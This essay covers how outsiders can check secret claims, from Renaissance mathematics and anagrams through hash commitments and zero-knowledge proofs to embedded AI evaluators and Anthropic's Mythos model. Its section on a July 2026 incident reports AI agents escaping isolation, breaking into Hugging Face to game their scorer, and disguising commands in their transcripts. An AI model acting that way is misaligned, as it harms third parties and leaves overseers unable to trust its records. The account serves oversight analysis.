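In January 1539 Girolamo Cardano, a physician and mathematician in Milan, sent a bookseller to ask for the rule. When Tartaglia refused, the bookseller asked for the 30 problems and their solutions instead. Tartaglia refused again, because he thought Cardano would understand the rule as soon as he saw one solved case. His worry was reasonable. In the exact answer above, 10 is half of 20, and 108 is 10² + 2³, where 2 is a third of 6. A good mathematician who saw a few such answers could work out the rule. A result that is easy to check may therefore also give away the method.

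Cardano got the rule two months later by swearing never to publish it, but he published it in 1545, crediting both dal Ferro and Tartaglia. By August 1539 he had found that it broke down on x³ = 9x + 10. That equation has a real solution, 1 + √6, but applying the rule requires taking the square root of −2. Tartaglia didn't know how to handle such cases either, but he replied that Cardano had "not used the good method" and wrote himself a note about leading Cardano off the right track. Fior's type of equation never causes this difficulty, so the thirty correct answers could not have exposed it, nor could any number of further answers to equations of that type.

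### What makes a result easy to check

The prime factors of a large number are also easier to check than to find, since anyone can multiply them back together. The same is true of a proof in Lean or a flaw in a program. In each case the claimant says that something exists and can show it. A claim that something never happens usually can't be shown this way, because no single example can establish it. Tartaglia could prove that he had solved Fior's equations by showing the answers, but no list of answers could prove that he would never fail.

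A successful check can therefore give very different likelihood ratios for the result and the method. A wrong answer almost never satisfies the equation when substituted back in, so a successful check is overwhelming evidence that the answer is right, even if the claimant is a known liar. It is weaker evidence that the claimant has a general method, because he might have found the answers by trial and error or got them from a friend.

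### Anagrams

A scientist with an unfinished discovery often needed to be able to prove later that he had already made it. In 1610 Galileo wrote to Johannes Kepler and others that he had discovered "smaismrmilmepoetaleumibunenugttauiras". The letters rearrange into a Latin sentence meaning that he had observed the highest planet, Saturn, to be triple.

Kepler tried to solve Galileo's anagram and got it wrong. As Mental Floss' *How A Misinterpreted Anagram Predicted The Moons of Mars* explains, he expected Mars to have two moons because Earth had one and Jupiter apparently had four, and he read the letters as a greeting to the twin children of Mars. Galileo's next anagram announced that Venus has phases like the Moon's, but Kepler read it as announcing a red spot on Jupiter. Italian Journal's *Men Who “See” Stars* points out that Mars does have two moons and Jupiter does have a red spot, although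 Kepler had misread both anagrams.

Kepler's mistakes show that an anagram is a weak commitment. If its letters fit several sentences, a dishonest author can wait and choose the one that turns out to be true. Galileo's intended sentence, which said that Saturn was triple, was false because he had mistaken the planet's rings for two smaller bodies. The anagram could show when he made the observation, but not whether he had interpreted it correctly.

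The Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens discovered a moon of Saturn in March 1655. According to KNAW's *Huygens and Titan, Saturn's moon* (2012), he sent his correspondents an anagram, made up of a line of Ovid and a string of spare letters, which gave him a year to keep observing. In March 1656 he revealed the solution, that the moon circles Saturn in 16 days and 4 hours. The English mathematician John Wallis answered with his own anagram about an English discovery of the same moon, and later admitted that it was a hoax.

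In 1668 Wallis suggested an international standard to stop people from giving a cipher a meaning its author hadn't intended. BSHM's *Scientific Challenges and Encryption of Discoveries in the 17th Century Rational Mechanics* reports that Huygens had already proposed rules, including a limit of 60 letters. The limit would have helped because a long anagram usually fits more sentences than a short one.

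Robert Hooke, the English experimenter, published four anagrams in 1675. One was "ceiiinosssttuu", which stands for *ut tensio sic vis*, "as the extension, so the force", his law that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. Anyone who already suspected the law could write it in Latin and count the letters, even though the 14 letters have about 605 million possible orders. Hooke presented another anagram as a mechanical invention of enormous use that surpassed the fantasies of perpetual motion. That anagram committed him to a sentence about the invention but didn't show that the invention worked.

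Huygens found a use for ciphers that are easy to guess. In 1690 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz announced that he knew the curve of a hanging chain. Huygens sent him a solution in a deliberately simple cipher, which anyone who had the answer could read. Leibniz decoded it at once and pointed out that one sign differed from his own calculation. Huygens wanted to exchange ciphers before either man revealed his solution, so that neither could suspect the other of copying. Leibniz never sent one, despite repeated requests. BSHM doesn't suggest that he copied anything, but the exchange protected only Leibniz against copying.

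Isaac Newton's anagram about the calculus, in a 1676 letter meant for Leibniz, has a different weakness because it records a problem Newton said he could solve but leaves out his method. The problem was, in effect, to find the rates of change of quantities from an equation involving them, and the reverse. The Irish Times' *Discovering methods to cleverly conceal* argues that he would have had an unanswerable case for priority if he had explained the calculus in the letter.

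### Sealed envelopes in Paris

A sealed envelope avoids the ambiguity because it can contain the whole document. The Paris Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed deposits since 1735, and Pour la Science (2013) counts more than 18,000 up to 2012. The Academy's rules, *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), describe the purpose as giving a definite date to the discoveries that the envelopes are "supposed" to contain. The cautious wording is appropriate because the Academy doesn't read a deposit before accepting it.

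Some deposits contained excellent work. The mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin, a German-born soldier in the French army, sent one from the front in February 1940 and died a few months later. When the Academy opened it in 2000, mathematicians recognised him as a pioneer in the study of random motion. Édouard-Léon Scott de Martinville deposited his unfinished work on recording sound in 1857. *France's sealed scientific secrets are unlocked 100 years after submission* (The Connexion) reports that he had the envelopes opened in 1860, after he realised others were working on the same problem.

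A sealed deposit at the Academy could date a false discovery as reliably as a real one. In 1903 the physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays and which turned out not to exist. A narrow beam of the rays supposedly passed through an aluminium prism and made a screen glow faintly. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed the prism, but Blondlot's assistant still reported seeing the rays. Pour la Science found that Blondlot had sent in a sealed deposit with a very similar title before 4 of his 14 notes on N-rays. The deposits could prove that he had written down his claims by a certain date, but not that the claims were true.

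Even a correct idea may leave out the hard part. In 1901 Charles Bertolus of Saint-Étienne proposed in a sealed deposit that light bulb filaments should be made of metals such as tungsten, which can stand more heat than carbon. He was right, and tungsten bulbs became standard. But tungsten is brittle, and he didn't say how to make it into fine wire. Manufacturers couldn't mass-produce efficient bulbs until after 1910, by which time an engineer at General Electric had found a way to make the wire.

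A date is also useful only if it comes before other people knew the secret. The Boston chemist Charles Jackson claimed to have discovered that ether prevents pain, and the Academy registered his sealed packet in December 1846. By then surgeons had been using Morton's ether in public for two months. The packet could prove that Jackson knew about ether in December, but many people in Boston also knew by then. The Academy still relied on the packet's contents and gave prizes to both Jackson and Morton.

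### Hash commitments

A cryptographic commitment serves the same purpose as a sealed envelope, but no Academy has to store it. It uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 binary digits, usually written as 64 letters and numerals. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code.

With H for the hash function, a claimant commits to a document m and later reveals it as follows:

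1. The claimant writes m and generates r, a long random number.
2. The claimant computes c = H(r, m) and publishes c where many people will see and copy it.
3. Later, the claimant publishes m and r.
4. Anyone can apply H to them and check that the result is c.

A good commitment is *hiding*, meaning nobody can learn anything useful about the document from c, and *binding*, meaning the claimant can't find a different document and random number that produce the same c. Galileo's anagrams were weak in both respects, because they revealed every letter and could be rearranged into more than one sentence.

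Binding depends on the hash function. Some files must share a code, since there are more possible files than codes, but finding two files with the same SHA-256 code by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, a number with 39 digits. Older functions are much weaker. In 2007 the cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger published a code made with MD5, an older function, and said it contained their prediction of the next US president. But they had prepared 12 files that named different winners and all produced that code.

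Secrecy depends on the random number, which cryptographers call padding. Suppose a company commits to the name of a program with a dangerous flaw, and there are 5,000 likely programs. Without padding, an outsider could hash all 5,000 names in well under a second and find the match. Hooke's anagram had the same weakness. If the company adds 256 random binary digits, the outsider would also have to guess those digits, which have about 10⁷⁷ possible combinations.

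Long documents may need padding too. If a 40-page safety report follows a known template and only the final "pass" or "fail" changes, an outsider needs just two guesses. Padding is therefore the sensible default unless the claimant wants people who already have the answer to recognise it, as Huygens did.

A commitment lets a claimant prove possession of a secret before it is safe to publish, as Anthropic does with unrepaired software flaws. It proves only possession, because someone who had stolen the secret could commit to it just as easily.

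### Zero-knowledge proofs

An unopened commitment gives outsiders no evidence that the secret is any good, and opening it reveals the secret. In 1985 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described zero-knowledge proofs, which avoid this problem by convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A simplified relative of their examples uses remainders after division by some number n. Take n = 77. The claimant's secret is s = 10, whose square, 100, leaves a remainder of 23. Everyone knows 77 and 23, and the claimant wants to prove that she knows a square root of 23 in this arithmetic without revealing it. Each round goes as follows:

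1. The claimant picks a new random number r, say 6, and sends its square, x = 36.
2. The checker tosses a coin.
3. If it lands heads, the claimant reveals r, and the checker confirms that 6² = 36.
4. If it lands tails, she reveals r × s = 60. The checker confirms that 60² and 36 × 23 leave the same remainder, which is 58.

A cheat who doesn't know s can prepare for one result. If she expects heads, she sends the square of a random number as usual. If she expects tails, she picks the number she will reveal first and works backwards to a suitable x. But she can't prepare for both, because anyone who had both answers could divide one by the other to get s. Her chance of passing is 1 in 2 for each round and 1 in 2ᵏ for k rounds.

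Someone who knows the secret always passes, so the likelihood ratio after k rounds is 2ᵏ, which is about a million after 20 rounds. The ratios from each round can be multiplied, unlike those from a claimant's repeated demonstrations, because the checker tosses a new coin each round and the claimant can't predict the result.

The checker sees only r or r × s, and either one alone looks like a random number. He could have made a similar record himself by deciding the coin tosses first and then choosing numbers to fit, so he learns nothing about s from it. Nobody else should treat the record as proof, since the two of them could have agreed on the tosses beforehand.

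Anyone can find the secret by trial when n is 77. Real systems use an n with hundreds of digits. Finding square roots is then as hard as splitting n into its prime factors, the difficulty Cocks relied on at GCHQ.

In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that, given standard cryptographic assumptions, a zero-knowledge proof exists for any statement whose proof a computer can check quickly. One such statement is "I have a Lean proof of this theorem that is under a million lines long," so a laboratory could in principle convince others that it had such a proof without showing any of it.

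Most claims about AI systems don't yet fit this form, because the statement has to be an exact mathematical one. Cryptographers have built proofs of statements like "The model with this hash gives this answer to this question," although producing one takes far more computing than running the model. "This model can do a lawyer's work" and "This model will never help anyone build a weapon" don't qualify, because nobody has a mathematical definition of doing a lawyer's work or helping to build a weapon. A company could prove that its model achieved a certain score on a fixed test, but the proof wouldn't show that the test measured anything important. It also wouldn't show that customers were getting the same model, so the company could still cheat as Volkswagen did.

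### Ten correct stock tips

A claimant who can make many sealed predictions and open only the correct ones can look brilliant by luck alone. The best-known version is an old stock-market swindle. A tipster writes to 1,024 people, telling half of them that a share will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. A week later he writes only to the 512 who got the correct tip, again telling half that it will rise and half that it will fall. After ten weeks and 2,046 letters, one person has received ten correct tips in a row, and the tipster asks that person for money.

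A perfect record is stronger evidence for the recipient than for the public. Any particular recipient had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten correct tips from the swindler, so for that person the record is about 1,000 times as likely if the tipster can predict the market. But if one tipster in a million can do that and the rest are swindlers, the chance that this one is genuine is still only about 0.1%. For a newspaper reader who hears about the lucky recipient, the record has a likelihood ratio of 1, because the swindle always produces somebody with ten correct tips.

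Hash commitments put everyone in the newspaper reader's position. A claimant could publish 1,024 hashes under different names, one for every possible sequence of ten rises and falls, and later open the one that came true. The hashing would be flawless and the date accurate. Even without covering every sequence, a claimant who seals n independent guesses, each with a chance p of being right, has this chance of at least one success:

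1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1,024 random guesses at the ten-week sequence, that is 63%. With 100 guesses that each have a 5% chance, it is over 99%.

The remedy is to count every sealed prediction, not just the correct ones. The claimant can number the sealed predictions, publish them all in one place and promise to open every one by a fixed date. Outsiders should then treat any prediction still sealed after that date as a failure.

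The Paris Academy records sealed deposits in a register and allows each author only two a year, but an author could still use those two to deposit both answers to a yes-or-no question. Authors may also withdraw deposits unopened. Pour la Science found that few authors ever asked the Academy to open their deposits, and neither Blondlot nor any of his colleagues did so for N-rays. The deposits that authors chose to have opened are therefore likely to overstate how often depositors were right.

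Since 1976 the Academy has also opened deposits after 100 years, whether or not anyone asks. Julien Pomart, of its archives, told The Connexion that the specialists who read them often find work that reached a dead end or that someone else had taken further. Opening every deposit is the right principle because it reveals the failures too, though a century is a long time to wait for them.

Selective opening is much less of a problem for results like Tartaglia's. Luck can easily make a stock tip correct but will hardly ever produce a valid proof of a hard theorem. A proof is still valid even if the claimant threw away 1,000 failed attempts. As with OpenAI's 722 papers, the failures matter mainly for predicting the next result.

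### What a correct answer leaves unproved

Wallis, who wrote the hoax anagram, was also England's leading codebreaker. He wanted to be famous for his codebreaking but wouldn't explain how he did it. Leibniz pressed him for years to publish his method. Beeley recounts in *Breaking the Code* that in 1697 Wallis instead sent the editor of a Leipzig journal a French diplomatic letter written in numbers, with the key and the deciphered text. The editor didn't print it, so Wallis included it in his own collected works two years later.

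Anyone could use the key to check that the numbers turned into sensible French, but Leibniz doubted that Wallis could have found it from that one letter. The published solution couldn't settle this, because a stolen key would have produced the same text. Wallis told Leibniz that codebreaking had no fixed rules and depended on testing conjectures. This may well have been true, but it was also convenient for Wallis. Beeley argues that Wallis's status depended on keeping his methods secret, and that publishing them would have helped the people who devised the ciphers.

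A key with hundreds of entries has the same weakness as a long anagram, because someone could invent a key that turned a single short letter into almost any message. Decoding several letters with the same key is much better evidence. The collection Wallis prepared just before he died in 1703 would be very hard to fake, because it has 83 letters and 18 keys, an average of more than four letters per key.

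The collection still contained only Wallis's successes. He admitted in his autobiography that French ciphers had become so intricate that he had "failed of many". The 83 letters prove that he was a superb codebreaker, but a minister estimating his chances with a new French letter would also have needed to know how many he had failed to read.

Checking a result also can't show how much people helped produce it. The Turk, a supposed chess automaton that Wolfgang von Kempelen first exhibited in 1770, beat skilled opponents for decades. Its wins were real and spectators could check every move, but a strong human player hidden inside the cabinet was choosing the moves.

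## Reviewers who are shown what the public is not

Anyone who searched the Turk's cabinet properly could have told the rest of the audience whether it hid a chess player, without explaining how the machinery worked. Similarly, a claimant today can privately show an outside expert the mechanism or the evidence, and the expert can give the public a verdict without revealing the secret.

Kempelen let people look inside the cabinet. Before a game he opened its doors in a fixed order, while the hidden player slid out of sight on a moving seat. Spectators who reported seeing only machinery were honest but wrong about what the cabinet held. Before relying on a reviewer, an outsider therefore needs to know how much the reviewer saw, who chose and paid them, what the claimant could cut from their report, and whether they would have noticed a fault.

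### The Skipjack review

In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but leave the police a way to listen. The chip used Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and classified. Each chip had its own key. Two government agencies would each hold half of it, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves.

Cryptographers were reluctant to trust a secret cipher from an agency whose job includes breaking codes, so the government offered to show the design to outside experts. Five accepted: Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of the technology company BBN, David Maher of AT&T, and Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on DES. They were well qualified, but the government had picked them and not all were neutral. Denning had publicly argued for preserving police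 wiretaps, and AT&T planned to sell telephones containing the chip.

NSA staff explained Skipjack's design to the reviewers over three days in June. The reviewers then worked separately, met again in July and published an interim report at the end of that month. They found "no significant risk" that anyone would break Skipjack in the next 30 to 40 years by trying every key, and no significant risk that anyone could break it with a shortcut.

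Outsiders could check the first finding with simple arithmetic. A Skipjack key has 80 binary digits and a DES key has 56, so trying every Skipjack key takes about 17 million (2²⁴) times as much work as trying every DES key. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, it takes 24 halvings, or 36 years, to make up the difference.

The second finding required much more trust in the NSA. Five people couldn't repeat the NSA's own evaluation in a few weeks, so they relied partly on what the agency told them about it. Denning, for example, ran tests at the NSA with help from its staff. If the agency had deliberately hidden a weakness, the reviewers might easily have missed it.

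In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a fault in another part of the system. He was testing a prototype card that encrypted messages with Skipjack and attached to each one a block of data containing its key, in a form that only investigators could recover. A receiving card would not decrypt a message unless its block passed a check. But the check used only 16 bits, so a random fake had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing.

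A user could keep generating fakes and trying them on his own card until one worked. Each attempt took about 38 milliseconds, so finding one took about 42 minutes on average. The recipient could then read the message normally, but the police would recover a useless key. The delay was too long for a telephone call but tolerable for a file or an email. Blaze found this without knowing how Skipjack worked.

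The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998. The cryptographers Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir soon found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds, the repeated steps that scramble a message. Their attack was slightly faster than trying every key, but it didn't work on the full cipher. The reviewers had been right, although the public now knew that the safety margin against this attack was one round.

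The reviewers also wrote that Skipjack was only one component of a larger system, and they left the rest for a later report. Their verdict was good evidence that eavesdroppers couldn't break the cipher. But it had a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence that the police could always decrypt messages, because the reviewers would have said the same about the cipher whether or not the 16-digit check was adequate.

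### METR at Anthropic

Reviews of AI systems can also be too narrow. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses models that cause harm while a laboratory is developing them or using them internally. Such tests also can't show whether the laboratory's own monitoring works. Apollo, which runs such evaluations, wants evaluators to work inside the laboratories with the same access as employees.

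Anthropic announced an arrangement of this kind in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It compares the METR team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks.

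Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require cuts in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of its models' architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified. These are good terms, because a reader can at least learn that something is missing and whether the reviewer objects.

METR's first big report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had looser terms. Anthropic could cut "any non-public information", and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The work began in August, before the October announcement, which may explain the difference.

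METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent over eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed staff about fifteen times and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Outsiders can see one important piece of evidence, an index of benchmark scores that has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. But other reasonable analyses of the index give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the published evidence alone can't support much confidence in METR's estimate.

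METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the cuts more serious, since a second expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same documents. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what they are missing.

A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the uncut report. Pip White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying the missing material could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that the cuts make METR's work hard for others to verify. Liam Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

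Anthropic's reason, a fear of helping competitors, justifies keeping the evidence out of print, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse Byrne's request to show it to a committee that promises confidentiality. Anthropic could still worry about leaks. If it refuses again, it should explain why it trusts six people from METR but can't find a way to show the material to Parliament.

### OpenAI's four assessors

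OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can cut confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the company's pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but thinks the pilot falls short of the promise. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory taking part in the pilot, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

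The table compares the terms for METR at Anthropic with those for two of OpenAI's assessors.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
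| What the company can cut | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor can say about cuts | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Other limits on publication | No company veto | Staff interviews need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results about internal-only models |

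The last row contains the most important restrictions. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Employees may well know things about this that no document records. But if an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it may report any refusal to confirm, which partly offsets this restriction, but readers still won't know what OpenAI declined to confirm.

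Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about that model. A clean public report will therefore leave outsiders no better informed about OpenAI's internal models, much as the Skipjack report left them no better informed about the means of police access. Transluce will send its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on them, but the public would have to trust the committee too.

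OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce takes no payment and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which could be more useful than its verdict. Refusing to show a reviewer something is similar to Holmes's refusal to let Hunter compare blood tests, except that the usual excuse about competitors is weaker when the reviewer has promised confidentiality.

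METR is assigned to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts at tasks. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. It may make the models safer, but outsiders shouldn't count it as a fourth independent opinion.

### What investigators found after the Hugging Face attack

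In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate on its premises for six days. Their findings are the best example so far of what private access can add.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated, found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them joined the attack. The reviewers received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

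The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the code that would show they had completed a task, but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by cheating. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check. Nobody could have established the agents' motive without reading their reasoning, and an outsider who knew only about the break-in would probably have guessed that they wanted to steal the answers.

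The agents had also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained commands that an agent had successfully disguised as other commands. The disguises were small in scale, but they show that a reviewer with full access to the records may still see altered evidence.

The reviewers could easily have missed other things. OpenAI chose the dates and the seven questions they could investigate, which left out earlier incidents during training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They couldn't question the unreleased model behind most of the activity. The three reviewers also had far too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable". One of these didn't make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively when it submitted malicious code.

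OpenAI responded well when the reviewers complained about gaps. It had planned a two-day visit, but invited them back twice and supplied more complete data. It still limited them to quoting thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, though their private report contained more than a hundred. METR says that OpenAI made no other cuts important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes them. The review is decent evidence about the July attack, but it can't show that similar behaviour was absent from the periods that OpenAI excluded from it.

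### Reviewers who need to be invited back

A reviewer who criticises a laboratory too harshly may lose access to it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to check it, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. He says an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

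METR doesn't depend on the laboratories for income. It refuses payment for its assessments, and it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It does accept free computing, worth roughly $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation. But it still can't investigate a laboratory that refuses access. Government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, have the same problem when access is voluntary.

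METR admits in a footnote that, when writing the Hugging Face report, its investigators knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their claims and conclusions. The admission is to METR's credit, but it also confirms that the pressure exists.

The best reply is that METR has criticised laboratories and kept its access. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the company's report didn't adequately support this conclusion. It noticed, for instance, that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR published its original review alongside an updated one, so Anthropic couldn't erase the criticism by correcting the report.

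In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR has also published reports of weaknesses in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents.

These cases show that METR will publish embarrassing details. They are weaker evidence about what it would do with an alarming conclusion, because in both reviews of Anthropic's argument it agreed that the risk was low. Having several laboratories to review should help. Four companies took part in the same exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so a company that dropped out after a bad review would be conspicuous. Gyges is right that a reviewer with no legal power can't restrain a laboratory, but such a reviewer can still be informative.

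According to Anthropic, AI companies also pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This would be closer to ordinary auditing. Mowshowitz says OpenAI presents its pilot as meeting its commitments under the Accord. The pledge may lead more laboratories to use reviewers, but so far Anthropic and OpenAI have each chosen their own reviewers.

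It also isn't clear what an auditor would measure. An accountant can compare a company's books with established rules. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators in the Hugging Face case, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. She worries that talk of auditing is premature, and wants companies to publish evidence that other researchers can argue about. Her point applies even to a completely independent auditor, whose judgement nobody else could check.

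### How far a favourable report should move belief

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory says a model is safe and outsiders think there is a 50% chance that this is true. A reviewer would report favourably 90% of the time if the claim is true and, because some faults are hard to find, 30% of the time if it is false. A favourable report then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability that the claim is true to 75%.

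With a single review, a favourable report is equally strong evidence whether or not the laboratory can bury unfavourable ones. Burying a bad report doesn't make a good one any more likely, so the ratio is still 0.90 divided by 0.30. But if the laboratory buries every unfavourable report, the absence of a report is evidence against the claim. Its ratio is 0.10 divided by 0.70, or 0.14, which lowers the probability from 50% to 12.5%.

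A favourable report does lose value if the laboratory can choose among several reviews. If it secretly commissions n independent reviews and publishes one favourable report whenever it gets any, the ratio is:

(1 − 0.1ⁿ) / (1 − 0.7ⁿ)

Pressure on the reviewer does similar damage. In the third row of the table, half of the reports that would have been unfavourable come out favourable, because the reviewer wants to keep access or the company has cut the worst evidence.

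| What happens to unfavourable reports | Chance of a favourable report if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review, always published | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 75% |
| One review, buried if unfavourable | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 75% |
| One review, softened half the time | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 59% |
| Best of two reviews published | 0.99 | 0.51 | 1.9 | 66% |
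| Best of four reviews published | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.3 | 57% |

Softening is probably the bigger danger in the current AI arrangements, because the laboratories named their reviewers before the results came in. Outsiders can therefore count the reports, just as they can catch a dishonest tipster when his predictions are numbered. OpenAI's right to ask for a delay makes this harder, because outsiders can't at first tell a late report from a suppressed one. Apollo has promised two reports, and Transluce's six weeks began in early December. If Transluce has published nothing by spring and hasn't explained why, outsiders should lower their estimate of how well OpenAI tests its models.

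## Announcements of new AI capabilities

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company didn't release the model to the public. It gave about 50 organisations access through a scheme called Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before others had equally capable models.

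In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Mythos had found thousands of flaws of high or critical severity. They described only a few, because over 99% had not yet been fixed and the details would have helped attackers. Outsiders therefore had to judge a secret model without seeing most of its results.

### What outsiders could tell in April

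The announcement claimed that Mythos finds real flaws and, more boldly, that thousands of them are serious and that the model is far better at finding them than its predecessors.

The basic claim, that Mythos could find real bugs, extended a trend. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had reported 112 bugs in the Firefox browser, and according to Carlini and colleagues every one was real, so a newer model would be expected to find some too. But the claimed improvement was far above the trend. Anthropic had both models try to turn Firefox flaws into working attacks on a test version of the browser that lacked some of its usual protections. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos succeeded 181 times. The historical cases support a starting probability of only about 35% to 60% for a jump like that, so 50% would have been a reasonable initial estimate.

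Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the flaws, but it didn't apply to the false-alarm rate (how often the model reports a flaw in sound code), because an attacker couldn't use that number. Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, called the published examples a "highlight reel" and complained that outsiders couldn't tell how typical they were. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on a personal blog, points out that the cybersecurity section of Anthropic's 244-page technical report on the model contained neither a false-alarm rate nor a count of the flaws. These omissions were a reason to doubt that the model's reports were reliable, but a much weaker reason to doubt that some of them were right.

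Unlike a stock-market swindler, who would report only the successes, Carlini and colleagues disclosed some of their unsuccessful searching. The most serious flaw they found in the operating system OpenBSD came from about a thousand runs, which cost under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but they warned that this figure makes sense only in hindsight.

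Anthropic also published hashes of 15 documents about flaws it couldn't yet describe. It concedes in a footnote that the files "could be empty". The hashes had some value as a commitment, because Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. But Anthropic chooses when to report a flaw, and therefore when the 135 days begin. Fifteen unpublished documents are also hardly any evidence of thousands of flaws.

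### What the British testers found

Much better evidence came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which set Mythos its own tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI had also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and estimated that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos captured the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No other model had captured it, and the next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

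A model can't get through 32 steps by guessing, so even one success shows that Mythos can sometimes do it. How often it can is much less certain, because 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. No one was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not be sure that Mythos would be able to attack a well-defended system.

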